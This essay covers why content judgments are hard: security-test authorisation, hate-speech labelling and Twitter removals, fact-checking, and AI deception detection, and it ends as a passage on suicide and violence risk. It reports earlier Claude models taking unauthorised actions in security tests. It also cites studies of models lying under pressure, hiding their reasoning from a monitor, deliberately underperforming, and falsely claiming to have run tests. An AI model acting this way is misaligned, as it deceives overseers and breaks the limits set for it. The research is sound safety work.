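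A more basic objection is that checking who someone is doesn't check what they do. An employee of a verified bank could attack a competitor, and a thief who took over the employee's account would have the same access. OpenAI and Anthropic require stronger protection against account theft, and Anthropic monitors members for misuse, as it does in biology. OpenAI also says that wider access will require more confidence about which systems a user is targeting and whether the work is authorised. Identity checks still deter people who fear being traced and let a company remove someone it catches. But monitors, like the classifiers, can struggle to tell an authorised attack from a criminal one, because both can leave the same record.

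Even when an honest user has a valid authorisation, a model may exceed it without the user intending it to. TechSpot reports that earlier Claude models took unauthorised actions against real systems during security tests, and that Anthropic paused its external tests until it had added containment and monitoring. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Part of that scope is easy to enforce mechanically, since software can block connections to any address that the authorisation doesn't list. Someone would still have to confirm with the owner of the listed addresses that the authorisation was genuine.

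## Judging harassment and hate speech

A client can confirm whether a security test was permitted, but people who know every relevant fact can still disagree about whether an insult is hateful. Many disputes do depend on facts, though. For example, whether the message "Go back home" is hateful can depend on who sent it and to whom.

Whether the message "Go home" is harassment or hate speech depends on who sends it, to whom, and in what circumstances. A coach might send it to a player with a fever. A stranger who posts it under an immigrant's holiday photograph is attacking her for where she was born. Two comedians from immigrant families might say it to each other to mock the people who say it to them. A man whose former partner has blocked him twice might send it while she is out at dinner to let her know that he is watching her.

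Context matters even for phrases that seem to have only one meaning. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) searched a day of Twitter posts for nine phrases that call for killing or exterminating a group. They read all 90 matches and judged only five to be real violent hate. A tweet may quote such a phrase to condemn it.

Suppose a foreign-born politician criticises the police and a voter replies "Go back home". Two reviewers know who both people are and have read the whole exchange. One argues that the reply attacks the politician's origin, because nobody would say it to a politician born in the country. The other considers it the kind of rude reply that politicians have to put up with. No fact they could look up would settle the disagreement.

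### Why raters disagree

Disagreement that comes from missing context, careless labelling or a vague rule can be reduced. For example, *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) points out that when a text contains a reclaimed slur, one that members of the targeted group now use themselves, a rater has to know who wrote the text to tell whether it is hate speech. Showing raters the author's profile might resolve some disputes, though not all authors reveal which groups they belong to.

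Checking the labels also helps. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a collection of toxic comments (loosely, hateful, insulting or threatening ones), annotators reviewed their disagreements. They had originally given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and accepted different answers that were equally right, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, meaning that annotators read a comment differently but recognised that the other reading was valid.

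Vague rules are hard to fix with a sentence or two. In an experiment by Röttger and colleagues, detailed guidelines raised agreement among annotators, but a short definition did not.

Disagreement about values seems to be common when people judge harassment and hate speech. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, cites an earlier study that found subjectivity to be the main cause of disagreement about offensive language.

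People's experiences affect which comments they consider toxic. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) had 17,280 Americans rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five people rating each comment. The odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ participants as for others, other things being equal. The odds were lower for participants who often saw other people being targeted, perhaps because they had got used to it.

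Raters disagreed in some way about 85% of the comments. That figure overstates how contested ordinary comments are, because the researchers deliberately oversampled comments that divide people. Raters also used their own definitions of "toxic", so a detailed rule would have removed some of the disagreement. Collecting more ratings would not have removed the rest, because if 60% of people find a comment hateful and 40% do not, a larger survey only measures that split more precisely.

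### Scoring a classifier against individual people

Developers usually combine several raters' labels by majority vote, train a classifier on the results, and test it against labels made the same way. The labels of raters who disagreed with the majority therefore count in neither training nor testing. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) began a line of research that scores classifiers against individual raters to find out what share of people would agree with a classifier's decisions.

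Raters sometimes contradict themselves, so Gordon and colleagues first had to separate slips from stable opinions. They used 1.8 million comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds moderation tools. The collection includes about 100,000 repeat labels, from people who rated the same comment more than once. If a rater departs from their usual answer with probability p, two of their answers will differ with probability

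r = 2p(1 − p)

For comments that split raters about 60 to 40, repeat answers differed 29.1% of the time, which makes p about 17.6%. Suppose six out of ten raters call such a comment toxic. The share of people whose usual answer is "toxic" is then about

(0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176) = 0.65

Removing the slips changes a 60–40 split to 65–35, so most of the disagreement is still there.

Gordon and colleagues then considered an ideal classifier that always predicts the majority label, which would get a perfect score on the usual test. When they compared its predictions with individuals' stable opinions of the Jigsaw comments, its precision was 77%, and it caught only 49% of the cases in which a person considered a comment toxic. No classifier that gives one verdict per comment could do better overall. By contrast, an ideal classifier agreed with 91% of individual labels when recognising objects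 in photographs, and with 99.7% when picking the right meaning of an ambiguous word.

A real toxicity classifier scored 0.97 on the usual test and 0.73 on the new one. These scores measure how reliably a classifier ranks toxic comments above harmless ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The lower score may understate users' satisfaction, since people sometimes accept a decision they would not have made themselves. Still, a developer who saw only the 0.97 would think the problem was nearly solved.

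### Three ways to train on disputed labels

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, a paper presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) tested whether other ways of training would help. They used HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts in which three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on about half the posts.

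The researchers trained three versions of BERT, a language model much smaller than those behind today's chatbots. Suppose two raters call a post hate speech and one calls it offensive:

- With majority voting, the model learns that the post is hate speech, and the third rater's label disappears.
- With soft labels, the model learns the split itself, two-thirds hate speech and one-third offensive.
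- A per-annotator model learns to predict each rater's label separately. This one covered 106 raters and averaged their predicted labels to reach a verdict.

| | Majority voting | Soft labels | Per-annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where raters agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy where raters disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts with an "offensive" majority | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
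| Average confidence when wrong about posts split between hate speech and offensive | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

Accuracy fell by at least 22 percentage points on disputed posts whichever method the researchers used. Soft labels made no significant difference. The per-annotator model did worst, but it was much less confident in its wrong answers than the majority-vote model. This could help an operator who sends uncertain cases to a human reviewer, though the operator would also need to know how confident each model is when it is right.

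The accuracy figures are weaker evidence against the alternatives than they seem, because accuracy here means matching the majority label, so a model is marked wrong whenever it predicts a dissenting rater's view. The per-annotator model also averages its predictions, which Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge can hide the minority view again. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) had more success predicting individual raters' labels instead of the majority label, improving on their baseline by 22%. They wanted to estimate how members of the group that a text targets would rate it, since a majority vote can overrule them when they are a small share of the raters.

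The disputes in HateXplain are less clearly about values. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, raters split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues take this as a sign that people have different thresholds for hate. But "offensive" is the middle of three labels, so raters can disagree about it in both directions, and one would expect more disputes involving it whatever the cause.

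The researchers have better evidence that the raters' disagreements were not due to carelessness. HateXplain's raters had highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, both raters had highlighted at least half of all the words that either had highlighted. Some of these pairs highlighted exactly the same words. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) had already found that posts with low agreement still help to train a classifier, which also counts against treating their labels as random.

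Careful raters with the same values could still disagree if nobody had told them where offence ends and hate begins. According to the abstract on the conference's website, raters differ because they hold different values, but in the full paper Muhumuza and colleagues say only that the pattern is consistent with different thresholds. Their evidence supports the more cautious wording. They propose replacing the labels with a scale of harm, perhaps from 1 to 5, which should reduce disagreement if they are right. A platform would still have to decide which score is high enough to remove a post.

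### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even when developers settle on one set of labels, the verdict on a particular post can depend on chance. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained one toxicity classifier 40 times and another 20 times, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the starting point for training. They kept the 35 versions of the first and 18 of the second whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the original classifier's. These versions were not unanimous on 34% of sentences for the first classifier and 24% for the second.

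When versions of the first classifier disagreed, they split 86 to 14 on average. Gomez and colleagues' comparison to judges flipping coins is therefore too strong, since coin flips would split the versions evenly. The 34% depends on how many versions the researchers trained, because each extra version is another chance to find a disagreement. Two versions picked at random disagreed on about 8% of sentences for the first classifier and 7% for the second, which is a better estimate of how often the outcome would change if a company had deployed a different version. The rate is probably lower for ordinary posts, because the researchers used collections designed to be difficult for classifiers.

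The versions disagreed more often about sentences that had divided human raters, but also about some on which every rater had agreed, so human disagreement can't explain all of it. Chance also affected verdicts on some subjects more than others. For one classifier, the verdict depended on the random seed for 38% of statements about race, compared with 20% of those about women or men.

Newer systems often use a general language model to classify content instead of training a special classifier, but this does not remove the inconsistency. *xList-Hate* (2026) and *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (2025) both cite research in which different models classified the same content differently.

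Models can also agree with each other more than people do. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 34 people on posts about the 2024 US election. The most consistent combinations of models scored 0.70 on an agreement measure similar to kappa, against 0.62 for the most consistent groups of people. The people's labels varied with their politics, and the models may agree more only because they share one outlook.

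### How much hate speech Twitter removed

Disagreement is a reason for platforms to be careful about removing posts, but it does not explain why Twitter removed so little hate speech in 2022. Tonneau and colleagues started with all 375 million public tweets from a 24-hour period that September, before Elon Musk bought the company. They sampled 540,000 original tweets, in equal numbers from eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and four countries (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya). Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's own policy.

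Even with training and a written policy, the annotators' overall agreement (kappa) was only 0.50, ranging from 0.36 for the Spanish sample to 0.65 for the Turkish. The lead researcher then reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful, so one person's reading of the policy influenced the final labels. On average across the languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, for a total of about 225,000 original tweets a day.

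Five months later, the researchers checked which tweets were still online. They also had annotators label part of the sample for scams and adult content:

| Across the eight languages | Hate speech | Scams | Adult content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average kappa | 0.47, for hateful, offensive or neutral | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Tweets gone after five months | 20.4% | 56.5% | 50.0% |
| Removal rate above that of neutral tweets, other things being equal | 0.2 points | 29 points | 17 points |

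Twitter was responsible for only some of the removals, because users also delete their own tweets. Account suspensions, which are certainly Twitter's doing, accounted for 8.6% of the hateful tweets. Hateful tweets disappeared only slightly more often than comparable neutral ones.

Twitter did not remove the clearest cases of hate more often than the less clear ones, as would be expected if doubt about what counts as hate had held it back. Among the hateful tweets, 20.4% of those that all three annotators had flagged were gone, compared with 21.3% of those that only one had flagged. Violent hate was no more likely to disappear than other hate, although with only 60 violent tweets the study could have missed a fairly large difference. Musk took over about a month after the tweets appeared, so the results may partly reflect the new management, but the researchers attribute them mostly to the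 old team, which had weeks to act before the change.

A low kappa, like the one for scams, does not prove that a category is contested. Annotators gave the same answer more than 97% of the time for both scams and adult content. Tonneau and colleagues explain that scams are rare, which lowers kappa, and also harder to label consistently. The counts support both points. Out of 80,000 tweets, a majority of annotators flagged 148 as scams and 1,268 as adult content. Of the 955 tweets that at least one annotator called a scam, all three agreed on only 34, or about 4%, compared with 39% for adult content, which is a larger gap than rarity alone would produce.

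Sexual content is usually visible in the text, while a scam depends on whether the sender means to deceive, a fact the tweet may not reveal. Twitter seems to have found evidence beyond the tweets, since it removed most scams by suspending the account. Annotators agreed more about hate speech than about scams, as measured by kappa, but if they knew everything about the sender, a larger share of their disagreement would probably remain for hate speech than for scams.

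### What human review would cost

Tonneau and colleagues found that no classifier could remove hate speech by itself without either missing much of it or removing many harmless tweets. The most common mistake was flagging tweets that were offensive but did not attack a protected group. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 caught most hate but also flagged much that was not hate. This may be partly because its instructions defined hate more broadly than the annotators' rule did and included "subtle or implicit negativity". Newer models may do better.

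The classifiers were much better at deciding what people should read first. Half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. The researchers therefore simulated a system in which moderators start with the tweets that have the highest

priority = predicted hatefulness × log(1 + early engagement)

where early engagement is the number of likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. They assumed that each moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour and earns $20 an hour for English, with lower wages for most other languages. With the staff that Twitter reported in 2023, the system would have prevented about a quarter of engagement with hate. Going further would cost the following across all eight languages:

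| Goal | Reviewers per tweet | Moderators | Share of Twitter's 2021 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 3 | 21,665 | 7.9% |
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 1 | 7,222 | 2.6% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 3 | 26,654 | 16.6% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 1 | 8,885 | 5.5% |

Twitter's revenue in 2021 was $5.08 billion, so 7.9% is about $400 million a year. Preventing engagement with hateful tweets costs less than finding all of them because two-thirds got no early engagement. Preventing 80% of this engagement in English alone would cost 1.3% of revenue, while Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10%. Doing the same for German would cost about $21 million a year, less than half the maximum fine under the German law of the time.

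Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms spend their money rather than technical limits. Their simulation shows that Twitter could have afforded to have moderators read far more hateful tweets. But it assumes that moderators recognise every hateful tweet they read, even though the study's own annotators agreed only moderately on which tweets were hateful. It also doesn't count the harmless tweets that moderators would remove by mistake. The simulation uses engagement in the first ten minutes both to choose which tweets to review and to measure the harm prevented. Real moderators would act too late to prevent that engagement, so the benefit depends on whether later engagement follows the same pattern.

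### Who should set the standard

Hiring more moderators would not settle which standard they should use. One option is to hold everyone to the same rule. Gomez and colleagues apply human rights principles to moderation, and these principles support that option because they require restrictions on speech to follow a known rule and treat people equally.

The main objection is that a single threshold suits few people. When Perspective, Jigsaw's widely used classifier, rated comments as 90% likely to be toxic, only half of the participants in a survey by Kumar and colleagues agreed. Giving each person their own threshold improved accuracy by 86% on average. Personal thresholds work well for filtering someone's own feed, but a platform would still need a common rule for deciding whether to remove a threat against somebody else.

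Communities could also write their own rules. Members of a forum know its jokes and its reclaimed words, and they may accept a rule more readily if they helped write it. But the people a community attacks are often outsiders, who have no say in its rules. Smaller groups don't always agree either. Gordon and colleagues cite a study of a popular Reddit forum in which moderators disagreed with each other on 29% of removed posts.

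Gordon and others later developed jury learning, a method in which an operator chooses the make-up of a jury and a model predicts how raters of that kind would vote. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reports that moderators who tried it chose juries more diverse than the full pool of raters, and that 14% of decisions changed. The method makes it clear whose judgment counts, but an operator can choose a jury to get a particular result. Juries also need ratings from members of the groups that hate speech targets. Muhumuza and colleagues warn that this work exposes those raters to more abuse, and call for fair pay, voluntary participation and mental health support.

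Others would leave more speech up because, when informed people can't agree that a post is hateful, removing it silences its author based on a judgment that many reject. The objection is that leaving the post up harms the people it targets. Tonneau and colleagues cite research linking exposure to hate speech with worse mental health and with violence. They also expect fewer mistakes about extreme hate, because their annotators agreed more when separating violent hate from other hate, with a kappa of 0.65. But that was a different task, in which two annotators looked only at tweets already labelled hateful, so it is weak evidence that people agree more about extreme cases. A platform could restrict speech less by showing hateful posts to fewer people instead of deleting them, but it would still have to decide which posts are hateful.

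## Judging deception by people and by models

A deceptive post may look exactly like an honest one, whereas a reader can see what is hateful in a hateful post, even if other readers disagree. Deception means trying to make someone believe something the deceiver thinks is false. An investigator therefore needs evidence of what the speaker believed and what they wanted the listener to believe, which is a separate question from whether the statement is false.

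A tourist who misreads a map and gives wrong directions says something false but deceives nobody. An actor says things he believes to be false without wanting the audience to believe them. A seller who truthfully says that a car passed its last inspection, but doesn't mention that it crashed a week later, deceives with a true statement. A man who thinks the bank is shut and tells a rival that it is open has lied and tried to deceive her, whether or not it is open.

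Intent can matter as much as content, which helps to explain why raters who saw only tweets agreed so little about scams. Some research labels still require raters to judge intent. When Wang and colleagues had people label posts about the 2024 US election, their definition of speculation included spreading unverified claims for political advantage. The raters saw only the post, so they had to guess whether the poster was seeking that advantage.

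### Checking what people claim

Anyone can use a record to check some claims, such as how a senator voted. Other claims mislead even though their figures are correct. Suppose 9,500 of a town's 10,000 residents are vaccinated, and a disease puts 1% of them and 10% of the unvaccinated in hospital. The hospital then treats 95 vaccinated patients and 50 unvaccinated ones. A post saying that most patients were vaccinated would be true, but many readers would wrongly conclude that the vaccine does not work. A checker can confirm the figures but has to judge what readers will infer and how much context the writer owed them.

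When the science is disputed, there is no settled record to check claims against. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that Covid-19 was man-made, but in May it started allowing the same claims because the origin of the virus was under renewed investigation.

Professional fact-checkers choose a claim, look for the original evidence, and publish a verdict with their sources. They agree well on claims with a clear answer. Lee and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" Fact Checkers*, compared 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked. After allowing for small differences between the rating scales, they found only one conflicting verdict. Lim (2018), in *Checking How Fact-Checkers Check*, found much less agreement on statements in the middle of the scale, where a checker has to decide how misleading a partly true claim is.

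Community Notes, on the social network X, relies on volunteers instead. Meta adopted a similar system in 2025 when it ended its US fact-checking programme. The core of X's published method works like this:

1. A volunteer writes a note correcting or adding context to a post. Other volunteers rate it as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).
2. A program searches for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings under the formula below.
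3. X shows the note to everyone if its note term reaches about 0.40.

predicted rating = constant + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The constant reflects how generous ratings are overall, and the rater term reflects how generous this rater is. The viewpoint factors are positive or negative numbers that the program infers from which raters tend to agree with each other, without being given labels for left or right. The program penalizes large note terms more than large viewpoint factors, so it attributes approval to shared viewpoint where it can, and the note term captures what the other terms don't explain.

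Suppose the constant is 0.30, every rater term is zero, and 90 of 100 raters have a viewpoint of +1 while the other 10 have −1:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Note term | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Predicted rating from a +1 rater | 0.30 + 0.42 + 0.05 = 0.77 | 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.45 = 0.90 |
| Predicted rating from a −1 rater | 0.30 + 0.42 − 0.05 = 0.67 | 0.30 + 0.15 − 0.45 = 0.00 |
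| Average over the 100 raters | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Shown? | Yes | No |

Note B has the higher average, but only because its supporters outnumber its opponents. X shows Note A because both sides find it helpful.

Agreement between people who usually disagree is good evidence that a note is not just partisan. It is weaker evidence that the note is true, since people on both sides can share a mistake and the volunteers rate helpfulness, not truth. The absence of a note is even weaker evidence that a post is accurate. An accurate note on a divisive subject may never win over the other side, and Note B could be the accurate one.

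The notes that X does show seem to be mostly right, at least on medical questions. In *JAMA*, Allen and colleagues (2024) judged about 97% of 205 notes about Covid-19 vaccines entirely accurate. Vaccines are a favourable test, though, because volunteers can cite a large body of published research.

Coverage and speed are much worse. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group critical of X, studied 283 misleading election posts for which volunteers had proposed accurate notes. For 74% of these posts, X had not shown the notes to all users. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that more than 90% of proposed notes never appeared publicly, and that those that did took an average of 14 days, down from more than 100 in 2022. A few very late notes can raise that average, but even a note that appears a day late misses much of a post's audience. X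 has since let AI programs draft notes, which speeds up the writing, but people still have to rate them.

Fact-checkers are few and also slow, but they can publish a verdict that one political side rejects. This makes them more useful when a record exists and opinion is divided. Neither system establishes what the author of a post believed.

### Why known examples of deceptive models are scarce

Platforms often don't need to know whether an author is sincere, because a false claim about a vaccine can do harm even if its author believes it. AI developers have more reason to find out whether a model is trying to mislead them, because such a model might behave well in every test and badly afterwards. Several research groups are therefore building deception detectors, including probes that read a model's internal activity while it answers.

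Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that nobody can yet tell how well deception detectors work. A detector can be scored only on examples known to be deceptive or honest, and they think the necessary examples are lacking. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. For example, a model might deliberately do badly on a test because it expects this to get it released.

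Misleading behaviour can also be a learned habit. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or may have learned only that whining opens the door. An observer could learn more by seeing whether the dog changes its approach when its owner is plainly sceptical. Smith and colleagues see the same ambiguity in a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor missed. The model may have been hiding its reasons, or may only have acquired a habit of harsher wording.

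Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is being deceptive. In one test scenario, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House after a security incident that nobody else knows about. The president asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. The answer contradicts the prompt, but the model may have been writing fiction for a reader who knew it was fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers, an answer it seldom gave for prompts from real users. They added this question because asking directly whether the prompts were realistic might have made the model suspicious.

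A prompt may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, the effect disappeared. They conclude that the original prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case it was not lying when it called itself Qwen. A researcher who had asked Gemini its name in another conversation and assumed its belief had not changed would have labelled an honest answer deceptive.

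These cases are hard partly because observers usually infer beliefs from both actions and motives. If a hungry animal ignores a box of food, it probably does not know the food is there. But nobody is sure what, if anything, a language model wants, and a chatbot that only talks takes no actions that could contradict its words.

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the problem:

| Workaround | Advantage | Remaining difficulty |
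|---|---|---|
| Look for statements the model believes to be false, and ignore intent | Such statements are easier to produce | Someone still has to establish the belief and decide whether fiction counts |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | A stated plan to deceive is usually clear evidence | A silent deceiver gets the label "honest" |
| Train a belief or a habit of lying into a model | Researchers know what they tried to instil | Training may produce a reflex, or the belief may not take hold |
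| Study deception that arises naturally in realistic tasks | Actions can contradict words | There are more innocent explanations to rule out |
| Train on simple lies and hope that detection carries over | This has often worked in machine learning | Nobody can confirm it without examples of the real thing |

They consider all five useful but none sufficient, though they do not think the problem is insoluble. Their argument is strongest against a claim that some detector recognises strategic deception, and weaker when the facts are on record. If a coding agent says it ran the tests and the log shows it never did, a checker can establish that the report was false, and the agent could see the log. Only the intent remains uncertain, and a developer may not need to know it before fixing the problem.

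### Asking a model what it believes

MASK, a test from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tries to establish a model's belief before deciding whether it has lied. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, wrote 1,500 examples, each built around a factual statement such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has four steps:

1. The researchers give the model a task that creates pressure to misstate the fact, such as drafting a press statement for someone whom the truth would embarrass.
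2. In separate conversations they ask about the same fact three times without pressure. For yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions.
3. Another language model reads the answers and records which version of the fact each one asserts. If the neutral answers conflict, the model counts as having no belief.
4. A program compares the statement with the belief and counts a contradiction as a lie.

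Ten leading models of early 2025 lied in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of examples. Models trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs but lie more often. Evasive answers do not count as lies, so a model could improve its score by dodging the question.

The last step is mechanical, but the third needs judgment. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their verdicts matched the automated process's in 86.4% of cases. They relied on scenarios in which a false answer would plausibly mislead someone, and did not measure intent. The White House scenario is one of the MASK scenarios in which the prompt supplies the facts. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that MASK includes no neutral questions for these scenarios. There is therefore no independent evidence that the model took the story seriously.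 MASK is more convincing as a comparison of how readily models say false things under pressure than as a source of labels for individual answers.

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, collects honest and deceptive answers from six kinds of situation, including some with models that researchers had trained to lie. It defines a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. In an early version of one scenario, the model was given a biology question and told that the right answer would help the user build a bioweapon. Smith and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 3 often chose a wrong answer and then explained that it had done so deliberately, which suggests it wasn't trying to deceive the user. Kretschmar and colleagues have since made the scenario less heavy-handed.

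### Training models to lie

A model trained to lie gives researchers more control, provided that it believes the opposite of what it says. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined seven existing families of such models for Britain's AI Security Institute and found little evidence that the models held those opposite beliefs. One had supposedly learned that its user was a woman, but in new situations it assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

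They then trained 13 models of their own, each with a secret that it mentioned in its written reasoning but denied in its answers. One model's secret was that its user was female. When asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender, but when asked to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, it used the feminine "contente". The translation supports the label because the model used information it had denied having. Across such tasks, the gender models built on the newer of two base models behaved as intended 78% of the time, compared with 60% for those built on the older one.

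Cooney and colleagues tried four detectors on these models and on ordinary models that prompts had told or pressed to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.50:

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe read as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
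| Unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Another model reading the written reasoning | not given here | 0.82 |

The third method comes from *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), which reported that the method worked on several kinds of lie it was not trained on. The fourth had an advantage because the researchers kept only lies that showed up in the written reasoning. They also found an error in how an earlier probe study set its threshold. After correction, that probe caught 73.2% of lies at a 1% false positive rate, compared with the 96% or more that the study had reported. Cooney and colleagues conclude that detectors may help as one auditing tool among several but cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

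A more optimistic reply came in October. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept much of the criticism and leave intent aside. They look for knowing falsehoods, and count a model as believing something if any of three conditions holds:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the output of a tool the model has just used.
- The model says it reliably once the researchers remove whatever was pressing it to say the opposite.
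- The model could not have done well in training without learning it.

The researchers trained probes on about 153,000 conversations, nearly all labelled by the first condition, where a reader can check the statement against the text. They then tested the probes on lies that no reader could identify. For example, two models might both deny having a hidden goal when only one has it. The researchers used one of their own trained models and seven from Cooney and colleagues.

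One score in the results is the chance that a detector rates a random lie above a random honest answer. The main probe scored between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight models and above 0.80 on two more, a large improvement on the 0.75 that the best probes reached in the earlier study. But a much simpler method did equally well. It compares the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" when asked whether it answered truthfully. Its median score was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

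The eighth model, trained to do badly at maths on purpose, scored only 0.63. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues argue that it probably did not believe it had this goal when asked, so its denial was not a lie. The score rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the model underperforming. Their explanation is plausible, and they support it with a second method of reading the model's internal activity. But the case also shows why circular reasoning is hard to avoid. When a detector and a label disagree, someone has to decide which is wrong, and researchers who decide by trusting the detector are no longer testing it.

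The researchers also used the models' reasoning, which the probes did not see, to choose the examples, so the test included only lies that the models had spelled out there. The scores therefore leave open Smith and colleagues' objection that a detector might miss a model that never puts its plan into words.

### Testing detectors on unprompted lies

Most training examples come from models that were told to lie, while developers worry about models that lie without being told to. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, compared the two directly. They collected nearly 3,000 deceptive answers from each of two Llama models, mostly by adding an instruction to deceive. The smaller model produced 271 of its answers without that instruction, and the larger produced 122.

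The researchers paired each deceptive answer with a truthful answer to the same question. Their detectors gave the deceptive answer the higher score in 90 to 100% of pairs when the model was following an instruction, but in only 53 to 72% when it was not. At the threshold the researchers used in practice, the detectors flagged 9% of the smaller model's unprompted lies and 2% of the larger one's.

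Some of those misses may be mistakes in the labels. In one case, a religious leader asked how safe a system's shipments were after an audit had found that explosives disguised as religious artefacts had passed through it. The "truthful" and "deceptive" answers both disclosed the explosives in nearly the same words. Another language model produced the labels, and it classed 30% of one model's 200 answers as deceptive under a stricter version of its instructions, compared with 23.5% under a looser one. A person who reviewed the 27 answers on which the two versions differed called nine deceptive, 11 truthful and seven ambiguous. Omissions were often hard to label. Asked whether a museum was ready for a gala, one model praised a new desk and did not mention that a prized vase was probably a fake. The looser version did not class that answer as deceptive, but the stricter version and the human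 reviewer did.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found that more of the signal carried over from instructed to unprompted deception. In a single Llama model, a probe trained on instructed deception reached a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on unprompted deception, close to the 0.93 of a probe trained on unprompted examples. It was much worse at identifying the type of deception, recognising 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions. A probe trained on unprompted deception and tested on instructed deception did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.98. The unprompted deception was not entirely spontaneous, because the scenarios gave the model a reason to deceive.

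Part of the trouble may be that an instruction to lie differs from a lie. Probes trained to tell instructions to be honest from instructions to deceive did not consistently rank actual lies above honest answers in a game described in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026). In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a standard probe of this kind on MASK's questions about well-known facts. Its ranking score was 0.374, worse than guessing. A probe whose training instructions described dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697, but the researchers picked it after seeing the results. They recommend that a developer decide which kind of deception it fears most and train a probe for that.

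A probe with a high ranking score can also have a low catch rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a score of 0.979 for a probe designed to detect falsified statements by AI agents. With its threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the falsified runs, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. The probe also read the internal activity of GLM-4.7-Flash while that model replayed transcripts written by Gemini. It can therefore only have detected something in the text that tends to accompany falsification, not what Gemini believed.

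## Judging risk of suicide and violence

When a chatbot user writes about wanting to die or to kill someone, the safeguard has to estimate what that person will do next, and nothing has happened yet that could make the estimate right or wrong. This differs from judging whether a model believes what it says, which is already a fact when the model speaks, even if nobody can find out.

Later events do not always show whether a company judged a risk correctly. Suppose a company warns the police about a man who has described killing his neighbour. Officers visit him, and a year later the neighbour is unharmed. The visit may have saved a life, or the man may never have meant what he wrote. If the company counted every warning without later violence as a false positive, it would count the warnings that prevented violence as errors. A company that stays silent may also never learn the outcome, since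 a user who survives a suicide attempt may tell nobody.

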